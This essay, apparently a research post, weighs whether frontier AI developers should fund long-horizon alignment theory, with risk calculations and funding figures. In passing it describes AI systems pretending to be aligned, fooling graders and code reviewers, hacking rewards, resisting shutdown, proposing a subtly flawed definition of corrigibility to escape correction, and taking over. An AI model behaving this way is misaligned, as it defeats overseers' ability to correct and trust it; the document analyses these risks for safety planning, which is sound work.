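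Another critic doubts that developers would assign the work to AI at all, because a company's systems probably won't pursue research that its leaders don't respect. The critic concludes that researchers should spend their time winning credibility. Nesov, a commenter, replied in 2025 that companies sell access to nearly their best models, and anyone can set them to work on agent foundations. That was mostly true then and is somewhat less so now. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, for example, came from a model that outsiders couldn't use. If progress speeds up, even a three-month delay in access could leave outside researchers with much weaker tools, and companies may keep most of their computing power for themselves.

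Some commenters reject the plan because the AI doing the research may itself be misaligned. This matters a great deal for definitions but much less for proofs, since a trusted checker can reject a bad proof whatever the motives of the system that wrote it. An AI that wanted to avoid correction could propose a definition of "corrigible" with a subtle gap and prove only true theorems about it. People would need to understand the subject well enough to notice the gap.

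Another difficulty, which Nesov's critics don't raise, is that an agenda too vague for a very good mathematician to take up may also be too vague for an AI system. In the early 2010s MIRI tried to turn alignment into problems that would attract mathematicians. A researcher in the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* now doubts that anyone can "feasibly point people at the parts of the problem that matter".

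One commenter guesses that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, and would instead spend the time on safety work on existing systems or on policy. The commenter also suspects that Nesov's argument appeals to theorists because it lets them carry on as before. That may be true, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Nesov shows that the work keeps some value when time is short, but not that it's worth more than the alternatives.

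### Will AI do the conceptual part too?

Christiano expects very rapid progress and still chose to lead a theory group. In *Returning to ARC*, he imagines that existing safety methods have started to fail and that governments or developers have bought some extra time, probably months or years. AI would be speeding everything up, but its conceptual work might still be "slop", produced to look good in the short term. AI researchers working in parallel would still have to wait for one another's results. People would be busy with emergencies, and might not understand an AI's solution in an unfamiliar field quickly enough to trust it. Work already organised into a clear programme would be much easier to hand over to AI.

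He also doubts that waiting would teach researchers much about the problem. In 2016 he described how powerful AI might work, and he thinks the description fits the systems of 2026 well. He expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI. Meanwhile, ARC's researchers use AI extensively, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its own work as possible.

Other people expect AI to take over the conceptual work soon. Forecasters call the missing ability research taste, the ability to choose ideas that will prove worth pursuing. Lifland and colleagues extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line and project a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, without assuming that AI speeds up its own development any further. In the version of their model that fits METR's estimate, AI typically had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That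 result comes from fitting a model to the pace of progress, and is weak evidence of how AI would choose between two definitions of agency.

New ideas, at least, seem easy for agents to produce. When Chen and colleagues made agents keep only methods that another model rated as novel, the winning methods scored 64 and 66 out of 100 for novelty on two faults, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In a later audit, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on flattery, so the ideas still had to be tested to find out which were good.

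AI research constantly provides quick tests of ideas, because a new training method either improves the model or doesn't. The research taste an AI system learns from these tests may transfer to subjects without them, or taste in those subjects may come later. Nobody has good evidence either way. If the taste transfers quickly, human theorists will do little to speed up the work. They may still be needed to judge it, since a developer who accepts a theory of safe AI from an AI system should want someone who can tell whether the theory's definitions mean what they appear to mean.

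This uncertainty affects which work to do first. One commenter on Nesov's post recommends putting off projects that need a lot of programming until AI makes programming easy. Another would focus on whether an approach can work at all and how to verify it. For agent foundations, that would mean writing down the cases that any proposed definition has to handle, such as the mechanical arm and the $10 note, before AI starts generating thousands of definitions.

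## Why should a frontier developer pay for some of this work?

The people who would write those cases down need to be paid. The argument that frontier developers should fund some of this work, and other work in the three programmes, has five premises.

1. Near-term safety methods may all fail together.
2. The three programmes would fail for different reasons.
3. A developer can't buy the work quickly once it needs it.
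4. Some of the work costs very little beside a developer's budget.
5. Developers create the risk, and they hold the models and computing power that some of the research needs.

Each premise is at least partly true, but they fit the three programmes unevenly.

### Near-term methods may fail together

Developers know that each of their safeguards is imperfect, so they use several at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this can help. Suppose there are ten methods, each with a 10% chance of failing, and any one that works is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they all fail in the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single method.

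Even a small overlap matters. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, considers two barriers that a single cause can sometimes defeat. The calculation is

chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

where c is the chance that a common cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails when there is no common cause. Suppose a coding agent's safety training and the model that reviews its code each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. Now add a 0.1% chance that the agent is deceptive enough to fool both the graders who trained it and the reviewer. The chance that both fail rises to 0.11%, eleven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

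Dung and Mai went through seven alignment methods and asked which of seven conditions might defeat each. The three cheapest are training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. By their analysis, five conditions could defeat all three:

- The model's capabilities run too far ahead of its supervisors.
- It learns early on to pretend to be aligned.
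- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, spreads to its behaviour in general.
- Its work is as hard to check as it was to produce.
- Its good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is inconsistent about one method, iterated amplification. Their summary table lists no problems with deception or collusion for this method, but their text says it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and evaluations, which are a large part of what developers do.

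In *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 statement on why he went back to the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano divides most current alignment research into three kinds and describes how each could reach a limit. Some researchers adjust training so that models generalise better, but very capable models may learn to do whatever scores well, however developers adjust the training. Others build monitoring and controls, which stop working once people can't recognise a malicious action even when somebody points it out. A third group tries to detect misalignment, but even if they succeed, they may have no way to fix what they find.

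Christiano's guess of a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down refers to this kind of failure. By "break down" he means that developers can't get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Three approaches with exactly even odds would all fail 12.5% of the time if they were independent, and 50% of the time if they always failed together. His 20–30% lies in between, so he seems to expect their failures to overlap partly.

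One commenter on *Returning to ARC* thinks that Christiano is too generous to the field and that most of what people call alignment technique is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks that vaguely reward good behaviour. The commenter adds that models from different companies seem to have caused cybersecurity incidents at similar rates, even though the companies approached alignment very differently. Christiano counts adjusting those training tasks as an existing method and is more optimistic that it will help.

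evhub (2025) is more positive about current models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic. If the only task is to train away faults that developers can easily detect, such as reward hacking, evhub expects them to manage it. The worry is that the harder problems are still to come. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely a joint failure is, and nobody has a way of measuring that. The premise needs only a chance too large to ignore, and it probably has that.

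### Would the three programmes fail for different reasons?

Formal methods and agent foundations mostly don't depend on a model being honest. A verified sandbox works the same way whether or not the agent inside it is honest, though faulty hardware could still defeat it. Agent foundations fails if researchers never find good definitions, and a model's skill at fooling its graders doesn't make that more likely, at least while people are doing the research.

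ARC's plan to predict failures from a network's weights won't work if the explanations it relies on are too hard to find. But Christiano argues that ARC's methods would probably work even if every competitive way of training a model taught it to game its training. He says other approaches depend on developers being able to make a model generalise well by adjusting some easily changed setting.

The science of deep learning fits this premise less well. Much of its promised benefit would come from better choices of training data and settings, which would help much less if no available setting produced an honest model. One commenter put ARC's work in the same category. Christiano accepted this description but said that ARC is willing to change training much more. It wants a loss that covers situations developers can't reproduce in a laboratory.

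Like near-term work, all three programmes could fail because a developer in a hurry doesn't use the results. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for the money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Of the methods they considered, those with the fewest other weaknesses have the highest tax, and they expect private developers to avoid it for fear of falling behind. They add that even a provably safe system may perform too badly for anyone to want it.

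*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* points out that even a fully independent barrier can reduce the risk too little, because it fails too often or acts too late. This fairly describes agent foundations at present.

### Can a developer wait until it needs the work?

Some of the work can't go faster with more people, and Christiano expects any extra time to be short. He thinks delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard, even after dramatic evidence of danger, and puts the chance of such a delay below 50%. He also doesn't expect researchers to learn much by watching current methods break down, because a model that hacks into Hugging Face for reward and one that tries to take over the US government could be doing much the same thing, except that the second is smarter.

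The premise is weakest for formal methods. AI agents verified the core of Signal's protocol in four weeks, and a developer that needs a verified sandbox next year can probably buy one then. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues more broadly that the alignment research people can evaluate by experiments or formal methods should be the easiest to hand to AI, and that a great deal of it might then help people automate the rest safely. If that works, a developer could leave much of the science of deep learning until later as well.

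A frontier developer would still need people who could judge definitions of terms such as "agent" and "corrigible", and it can't train them in an emergency. So this premise holds most strongly for agent foundations, whose benefits are also the most doubtful.

A developer can also value methods it doesn't expect to use, and Dung and Mai suggest keeping some in reserve. For example, nobody yet knows whether current training will produce models that seriously resist shutdown. If it does, developers would be much better off having already worked out another way to train agents, even one they had previously rejected as too costly.

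### What would it cost?

Anthropic's figures are the easiest to use because the company has filed to sell shares. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A theory programme costing $10 million a year, enough for about 30 researchers at $300,000 each, would come to less than 0.1% of that spending over the same six months.

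Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing that it had booked at short notice, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, $10 million would cover about four and a half hours. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds on hand at about $131 billion.

These figures cover the cost of the research but not of using its results. If ARC succeeded and its method doubled the computing needed to train a frontier model, the extra computing would cost far more than the grant that produced the method. A developer would decide whether to use the method later, with much better evidence about whether it was worth the cost.

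A developer's ability to afford this work is also a weak reason to fund it, because a company with $131 billion could just as easily spend another $10 million on monitoring. Having the money rebuts the objection that there isn't enough, but it doesn't show where the next $10 million would do the most good.

### Why developers and not somebody else?

Governments and philanthropists could pay for theory too, and Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects are better placed to pursue methods with a high safety tax. The case for developers begins with responsibility, since a developer collects the revenue from its models while everyone shares the danger. Anthropic can't easily reject this argument by calling the danger imaginary, because it warns investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic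 says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

Funding research with no commercial return needn't conflict with a company's legal duties either. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

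Developers also have models and computing power that some researchers need. ARC's method would have to follow a network through training, and a law from learning mechanics is most convincing if it predicts the results of a very large training run, which few outsiders ever see. Agent foundations doesn't need this kind of access, beyond the use of good AI assistants. This is a reason for developers to give some researchers access, but it doesn't mean that they should employ the theorists.

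OpenAI makes much the same distinction in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which explains its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute set up. OpenAI thinks developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power, and says it devotes much of its alignment effort to methods that keep pace with its models. It says developers have no such advantage in many other kinds of useful research. Independent teams can test different assumptions and pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans.

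OpenAI gives a further reason, close to the first two premises. Progress towards very general AI may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, so somebody should be doing research that would matter even if today's dominant methods don't scale. OpenAI wants a strong outside community doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case that happens. This is a notable admission from a company that relies on those methods, although a grant this size commits it to very little.

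### How much might a bet be worth?

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Achieving them would mean automatically explaining models trained on real-world data well enough to answer questions that we can't answer by sampling.

He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Counting some smaller ways ARC might help, he estimates that its work over the next few years removes a couple of percent of the risk, for example by cutting it from 20% to 19.6%.

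The fall in risk is much smaller than the 10% might suggest. If ARC has a 10% chance of success and removes 2% of the risk overall, a success would remove about a fifth of the risk on average, or less if the smaller benefits count for anything. This is probably partly because ARC's success would matter less if existing methods turned out to work or if somebody else would have found the answer anyway, and because a company might ignore the result.

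A reduction of 0.4 percentage points is still large for one small organisation. Fifty such projects, each independently removing 2% of the remaining risk, would together reduce a 20% risk to about 7%. Nobody has a list of 50 projects this promising, and Christiano himself thinks very few options compete with ARC.

He has an obvious interest in that view, since he runs ARC and gave these figures in a post advertising jobs there. He also joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. But Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. His estimates of the total risk also depend on what developers do. In the lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published in November, he compares the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if companies build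 AI as fast and as easily as they can.

### A bet against better implementation

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano concedes it is fairly likely that existing methods could in principle work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, and that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He says there is enough danger in these cases that a technical person should by default try to reduce it.

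A toy calculation shows what this does to the argument. Suppose there is a 25% chance that existing methods break down, and that every breakdown ends in catastrophe unless a long-horizon bet pays off. If the bet has a 10% chance of preventing the catastrophe, it saves

25% × 10% = 2.5 percentage points

In the other 75% of cases, existing methods can work. Suppose developers apply them badly enough to cause a catastrophe in 15% of those cases, and that the same money and people, put into better implementation, would reduce that by a tenth. This saves

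75% × 15% × 10% = 1.1 percentage points

So the bet is more than twice as good, but the result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows.

| Chance that existing methods break down | Chance that the bet then prevents a catastrophe | The bet saves | Better implementation saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | **2.5 points** | 1.1 points |
| 25% | 4.5% | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 25% | 3% | 0.75 points | **1.1 points** |
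| 5% | 10% | 0.5 points | **1.4 points** |

At 3% odds the order reverses, and few people would claim they can tell a 3% chance from a 10% chance for research of this kind. The order also reverses if the near-term work cuts bad implementation by a quarter instead of a tenth, since it would then save 2.8 points, more than the bet at 10% odds. If the value of the bet were halved because a developer might not adopt the result, it would fall to 1.25 points and the choice would be nearly even.

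The calculation gives a total risk of about 36%, which exaggerates the danger. When a commenter asked how his own figures were consistent, Christiano replied that people might still avoid a takeover after existing methods stopped working, by finding new methods or agreeing not to build AI they couldn't control. That lowers the value of any one bet, because people might have avoided a takeover without it.

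Anyone who thinks existing methods will almost certainly be good enough should spend the money on using them well. But for someone who shares Christiano's view of the risk, a bet with around a 5% or better chance of success can compete with near-term work, even though most of these programmes have delivered little.

### Do urgent problems need the same people?

A theorist who works on the definition of an agent for three years isn't spending that time monitoring agents that already break into other companies' computers. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* complains that developers supervised their sandboxes so poorly that they took several weeks to notice such attacks. Improving that supervision seems more pressing than the theoretical work.

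The tradeoff is real when the same person could do either job well. Christiano is probably the clearest case. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and he says he is passing up many other options to run ARC.

Many theorists would do less useful work if they weren't funded to do theory. A mathematician who works on logic may be a mediocre security engineer, and might not work on AI safety at all without a grant for theory. Funding university researchers doesn't take anyone away from a developer's monitoring team, though the developer could have used the money to hire someone for that team.

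It also isn't clear that a shortage of researchers causes poor implementation. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Robinson argues that companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that new rules won't be sufficient without a change of culture. If models go wrong because a company is in a hurry, adding five people to the safety team may help very little, and removing five may do little harm.

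This reply works for small programmes, but a developer that moved half its safety researchers to theory would have to take some of them off monitoring its current models.

### Is the record too thin?

ARC can't yet explain even some very small trained networks, agent foundations has produced no method that developers use, and the most useful result of deep learning theory helps companies train larger models. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* was "pretty confident that this will fail" and compared ARC's plan to a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but has little to do with P = NP.

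A low estimate of the chance of success already accounts for the small number of results so far. But nothing establishes that the chance is 10% rather than 1%, and in the toy calculation a 1% chance saves only 0.25 points. Better arguments help a little. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, Christiano says ARC's answers to its critics are much clearer in 2026 than they were in 2025, and at least bolder. Bolder answers are useful to a funder because they are easier to refute, but they aren't results.

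A developer doesn't have to settle the question in advance if it can stop paying. Suppose five-year programmes have a 10% chance of success, and half of those that will fail are clearly failing after the first year. A funder who drops those programmes at that point pays for an average of 3.2 years per programme instead of five, without losing any of the successes. Christiano expects that failure could well become clear within 6 to 12 months, so ARC is a cheaper bet than its odds alone would suggest.

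Agent foundations mostly lacks this advantage, so a developer might fund only the parts with a clear test, such as measuring natural latents in trained networks.

### Could better theory make AI more dangerous?

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* calls ARC's research "clearly dual use". Someone who can find a compact explanation of how a network performs a difficult task can probably use it to build a more efficient network for that task. Deep learning theory already has this problem, since it produced µP, which makes large models cheaper to tune. *What just happened?* goes further, arguing that no widely used definition of "alignment research" now picks out work that is robustly good for the world.

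The possible benefit is small enough that speeding up AI could cancel it out. If ARC's work cut the risk from 20% to 19.6% but also sped up AI enough to add 0.4 percentage points, the risk would still be 20%.

One reply is that frontier developers already spend billions of dollars on making models more capable. A small theory group is unlikely to add much to that, and someone else would probably soon find its commercially useful ideas anyway. Fewer people are looking for explanations that would expose a dishonest model, so an idea about that is more likely to be one nobody else would have had. This is plausible for most results but much less so for a breakthrough, because a method that explained how large networks work would be valuable to every company that trains them.

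The objection also affects which work deserves safety money. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for theory that makes training cheaper, so a safety budget should go to the parts they would otherwise neglect. Agent foundations has so far produced little that companies can sell, and a proof that a sandbox is secure doesn't obviously make the agent inside it smarter. When a result looks risky, researchers can also keep the details private, but then outsiders can't check it.

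### Could a small research budget be cover for racing?

A developer might spend 0.1% of its budget on theory, mention this in every speech about safety, and still build self-improving AI as fast as it can. Critics already suspect something like this of Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the company's prospectus plays down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He adds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

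Even if a company paid for the theorems to improve its reputation, they would be just as true and anyone could use them. But critics worry that the grant would help the company avoid regulation. If a $10 million grant for theory led a government to postpone a rule that would have cut the risk by one percentage point, the harm would outweigh the good that Christiano expects ARC to do.

This is a good reason not to give a developer credit for safety just because it funds research. Christiano wants the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A grant is easy to verify, but it is almost no evidence of how carefully a company tests or contains its models.

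It is a weaker reason to refuse the money. Slow research and slower AI development support each other, and Christiano argues for both. But a researcher who depends on a developer's money may be less willing to criticise the developer in public, which matters when the developer's conduct is part of what needs criticising.

### Some funding or a large share?

The premises make a much stronger case for some funding than for a large share of a developer's safety budget. The argument about joint failure supports having at least one method that doesn't fail when the others do, and doubling that method's funding doesn't double its chance of working.

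Suppose a developer divides its money into equal blocks, and each block spent on better implementation saves 1.1 points, as before. The first block spent on a theory project gives the project a 6% chance of preventing a catastrophe if existing methods break down. The second raises that chance to 9% and the third to 10%. With a 25% chance of breakdown, the first block saves 1.5 points, the second 0.75 and the third 0.25. The developer should spend one block on the theory project and the rest on implementation.

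Near-term work has diminishing returns too, so a very rich developer might eventually fund the second block. And if a theory helps only once it is complete, the first block might achieve nothing without the second. That would be a reason to fund one project fully instead of giving five projects a fifth of what each needs.

Christiano takes a similar position, even though he has chosen to lead a theory project himself. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he says he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now thinks it should be "the large majority" of alignment work. He thinks "a bit of effort" is worth spending on the most promising fundamentally new methods. He doesn't say how much of the science of deep learning belongs in that majority. A theory that predicted when a coding agent's cheating would spread to other tasks would surely belong, but a proof about an infinitely wide network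 with random weights might not.

A large share would also be hard to spend well, because a field as small as agent foundations could hardly absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year without lowering its standards.

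## What do developers fund now, and how could they fund more?

Frontier developers fund some theoretical safety research, but only part of their spending is public. The best-documented example is the Alignment Project, a grant fund that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025.

### The Alignment Project

The fund began with just over £15 million. Anthropic was one of the first backers, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million (£5.6 million) is about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no separate figures for Microsoft or Anthropic.

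UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60 after expert review. About 1 application in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was about £450,000. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost roughly £18 million more. A developer that wanted to fund more work could have started with those 41, though some of them presumably deserved to be turned down.

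At least one grant clearly belongs to the science of deep learning. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method called Energy Conserving Descent. Today's methods make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach, but the new method should reach them with known probabilities. The researchers will test whether developers can use this to steer training towards complicated but aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Singular learning theory also gives reason to worry that training may favour the simpler, misaligned solutions.

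Another Stanford grant borders on agent foundations. Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. His colleague John Duchi leads a project that is harder to classify, on what data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

Other grants fall outside the three programmes. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This resembles guaranteed safe AI, except that the components communicate in ordinary language rather than formal proofs. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems. The ELLIS Institute (2026) is using its grant to study whether models can detect when they are being tested, which is closer to near-term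 safety work. These six grants are too few to show how the £27 million divides between programmes.

The government promised a second round for summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely that year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### What else do developers pay for?

Developers do some of the work themselves. Google DeepMind's researchers proved the world-model theorem and verified the core of Signal's protocol, and Anthropic worked with Theorem on the 123 verified libraries. Most of this is formal methods, which also has commercial uses. OpenAI has several safety teams, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists no public alignment agenda for the company and no named successor to Superalignment, its former team for aligning superhuman AI.

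Developers also fund outside researchers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a paid OpenAI programme of just under five months, with a preference for "empirically grounded" work. Each fellow has to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or dataset. An engineer could verify a useful piece of software in that time, but it is very short for someone trying to define an agent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta also fund outside researchers, though not always for work on alignment, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026).

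Much larger sums may come from the companies' charitable arms. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, had a stake in the company worth about $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it gave away only $7.6 million, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on aligning superhuman AI.

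In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society cope with AI. The grants cover biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and model safety, which includes alignment science. Zaremba doesn't give the amount for each area, so theory could receive a large share or nothing.

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, the top of the range in L.A. Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). The company's main example of how the money could be used is helping workers who lose out to AI. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the company will keep its own safety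 and interpretability research inside the business, on the grounds that this work has commercial value as well as public benefits. By that reasoning, agent foundations would fit the fund better than the company, because it has produced almost nothing to sell. Anthropic has not yet said who will be eligible for the money.

Philanthropists have paid for much of the rest. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two of its grants, totaling $1.6 million, to the group behind much of the safety work on singular learning theory.

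The table compares these sums with Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware's estimate of that spending is nearly $1.4 million an hour in the first half of 2026. The last row shows the first round of an OpenAI Foundation programme that Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced in *Public Data for Health*.

| Funding | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's computing |
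|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants to Timaeus | $1.6 million | 1 hour |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | 5½ hours |
| Open Philanthropy's technical alignment grants, 2024 | $12 million | 9 hours |
| The whole Alignment Project | about $36 million | 26 hours |
| OpenAI Foundation's health data grants | over $125 million | 92 hours |

The comparison leaves out whatever developers spend on theory in-house. None of them appears to publish that figure, and it could easily exceed all their outside grants for theory.

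Donations to an organisation don't always fund a research programme. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $3.4 million from a fundraiser. A decade ago much of this money would have gone to agent foundations, but MIRI now works mainly on policy and communication.

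### In-house teams, grants and pooled funds

An in-house team suits research in the science of deep learning that needs access to large training runs, because its members can watch a frontier model learn and ask the engineers why a setting changed. It also suits formal methods for verifying the developer's own sandboxes. But a company can reassign the team whenever a product is late, and may keep the results secret.

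Hiring can also damage the field outside the developers. Agent Foundations 2026 had places for about 35 people, so a developer that hired five of them would take about a seventh of the attendees. A professor who leaves also stops training students. Under the Alignment Project's rules, a grant ends if its holder moves to another university (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). A move to a company would presumably have the same effect, and could leave a research group without funding halfway through its project.

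Grants to outside groups suit agent foundations best, because the work needs little besides salaries. Even a small grant can start a project. Simon and colleagues began their paper on learning mechanics at a retreat that Imbue, an AI company, paid for. But a group that gets 80% of its budget from one developer may have to close if it publishes something the developer dislikes and the grant stops. With five equal funders, it would lose only 20%. Researchers who rely on one developer may also choose safer topics, even if the developer never threatens them.

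A pooled fund reduces this danger because researchers apply to a panel rather than a company. It could serve all three programmes, and developers wouldn't have to judge subjects in which they have few experts. The Alignment Project's panels had no stated preference between theory and experiment, or between quick results and distant ones. However, applications had to pass all five criteria, and in *How to apply*, UK AISI asks for clear, tangible outputs and a realistic plan. A proposal to find the right definition of "corrigible" could struggle to offer either. Pooled funds can also disappear when a government's priorities change, so researchers with grants from the first round can't count on a second.

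### Access, prizes and AI researchers

Compute and model access matter most for the science of deep learning and for ARC's work, and one can't replace the other. OpenAI's fellows get credits to use its models but don't get access to its internal systems. Credits let a researcher collect a model's answers, but estimating a learning coefficient requires the model's weights and gradients.

Computing the susceptibilities for the 9-billion-parameter reward model took about 2,000 chip-hours, which would cost only about $10,000 at an assumed $5 an hour. Access to a frontier model's weights, saved at many points in training, would help researchers doing this work far more than a larger computing budget. Developers have good reasons to refuse, since stolen weights could do great harm. They could instead run an outsider's code on their own computers and return the results, though the outsider would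 have to trust them to run it faithfully. A developer could also withdraw access after an unwelcome finding.

Prizes work well when a judge can recognise a solution. A program can score every entry in ARC's estimation challenge, for example, and a prize for verifying a given piece of software would also work. Agent foundations research is harder to score by program. One entry in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* gave a mathematical framework for how a system's earlier values shape the ones it learns later, but its author could only "gesture" at a full formal account. The contest relied on expert judges, including John Wentworth, and experts can reward a promising start that a program couldn't score.

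Prizes also leave the researcher with the risk. Suppose a problem carries a $1 million prize, and a good researcher has a 5% chance of solving it in two years of full-time work. The expected payout is $25,000 a year, with a 95% chance of nothing. Few people can live on that, so prizes mostly attract those who already have a salary.

Providing AI research agents may soon be the cheapest way for developers to contribute, since they already own the models and chips. Agents suit formal methods now because a proof checker can reject invalid proofs. In agent foundations, people would have to read the agents' work. If agents produced as many manuscripts in that field as OpenAI released in October 2026, each of the 35 people at the Carnegie Mellon meeting would have about 20 to assess.

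Developers have begun to pay mathematicians to review AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) describes a $15 million effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation. A similar fund for alignment theory could pay people to look for gaps in the definitions AI agents propose. This would also train the judges developers will need later.

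### What would make the funding credible?

A developer gains something from funding its critics, so outsiders have reason to check the terms, and those on publication are the easiest to check. The Alignment Project settles any limits on publication case by case, depending on the funder. A stronger rule would let researchers publish every result, including those that embarrass the developer, after a short fixed period in which the developer could look for security risks. The rule would need an exception for results that make AI more capable without making it safer, and someone other than the developer should decide when the exception applies.

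It is less clear whether backers influence which projects get funded. OpenAI promised that its grant would not affect the Alignment Project's choices, and its money went to proposals that reviewers had already vetted. But the fund's rules let each backer score applications by its own criteria, so a company could in principle fund only research it is comfortable with. A company could avoid that suspicion by giving the money before it sees the applications.

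Even independent panels draw on a small pool of experts, some of whom have ties to developers. The Alignment Project's advisers include a Google DeepMind scientist and Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. They advise on the fund's direction, and there is no evidence that they favoured anyone. Banning such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the work, so it makes more sense to disclose the ties and keep advisers out of decisions that affect their employers.

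Paul Christiano's position is more awkward because he founded ARC and sits on the board and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation. In his government role, he stays out of all matters concerning OpenAI. If ARC applied to the foundation for money, he would need to stay out of that decision too, and other applicants might still wonder whether they had competed on equal terms.

Long-horizon research also needs longer grants. The Alignment Project recommends 6 to 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months when AISI pays directly, and its grants aren't meant to cover a four-year doctorate. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and it may ask for part of the money back if they can't finish and have no valid reason. These terms are sensible protections for public money and suit a team verifying software, but a theorist may spend six months learning that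 a definition doesn't work. If that counts as failing to finish, theorists will tend to propose only things they already know how to prove.

A developer could instead offer five years of funding with one serious review. Suppose a group costs $2 million a year, the review comes after two years, and a group that fails it gets one more year to wind down. The developer is then committed to $6 million rather than $10 million, and the researchers are guaranteed at least three years of funding. The developer could pay the $6 million into an independent fund at the start, so that nobody at the company could cut off the money after the group published a paper critical of it.

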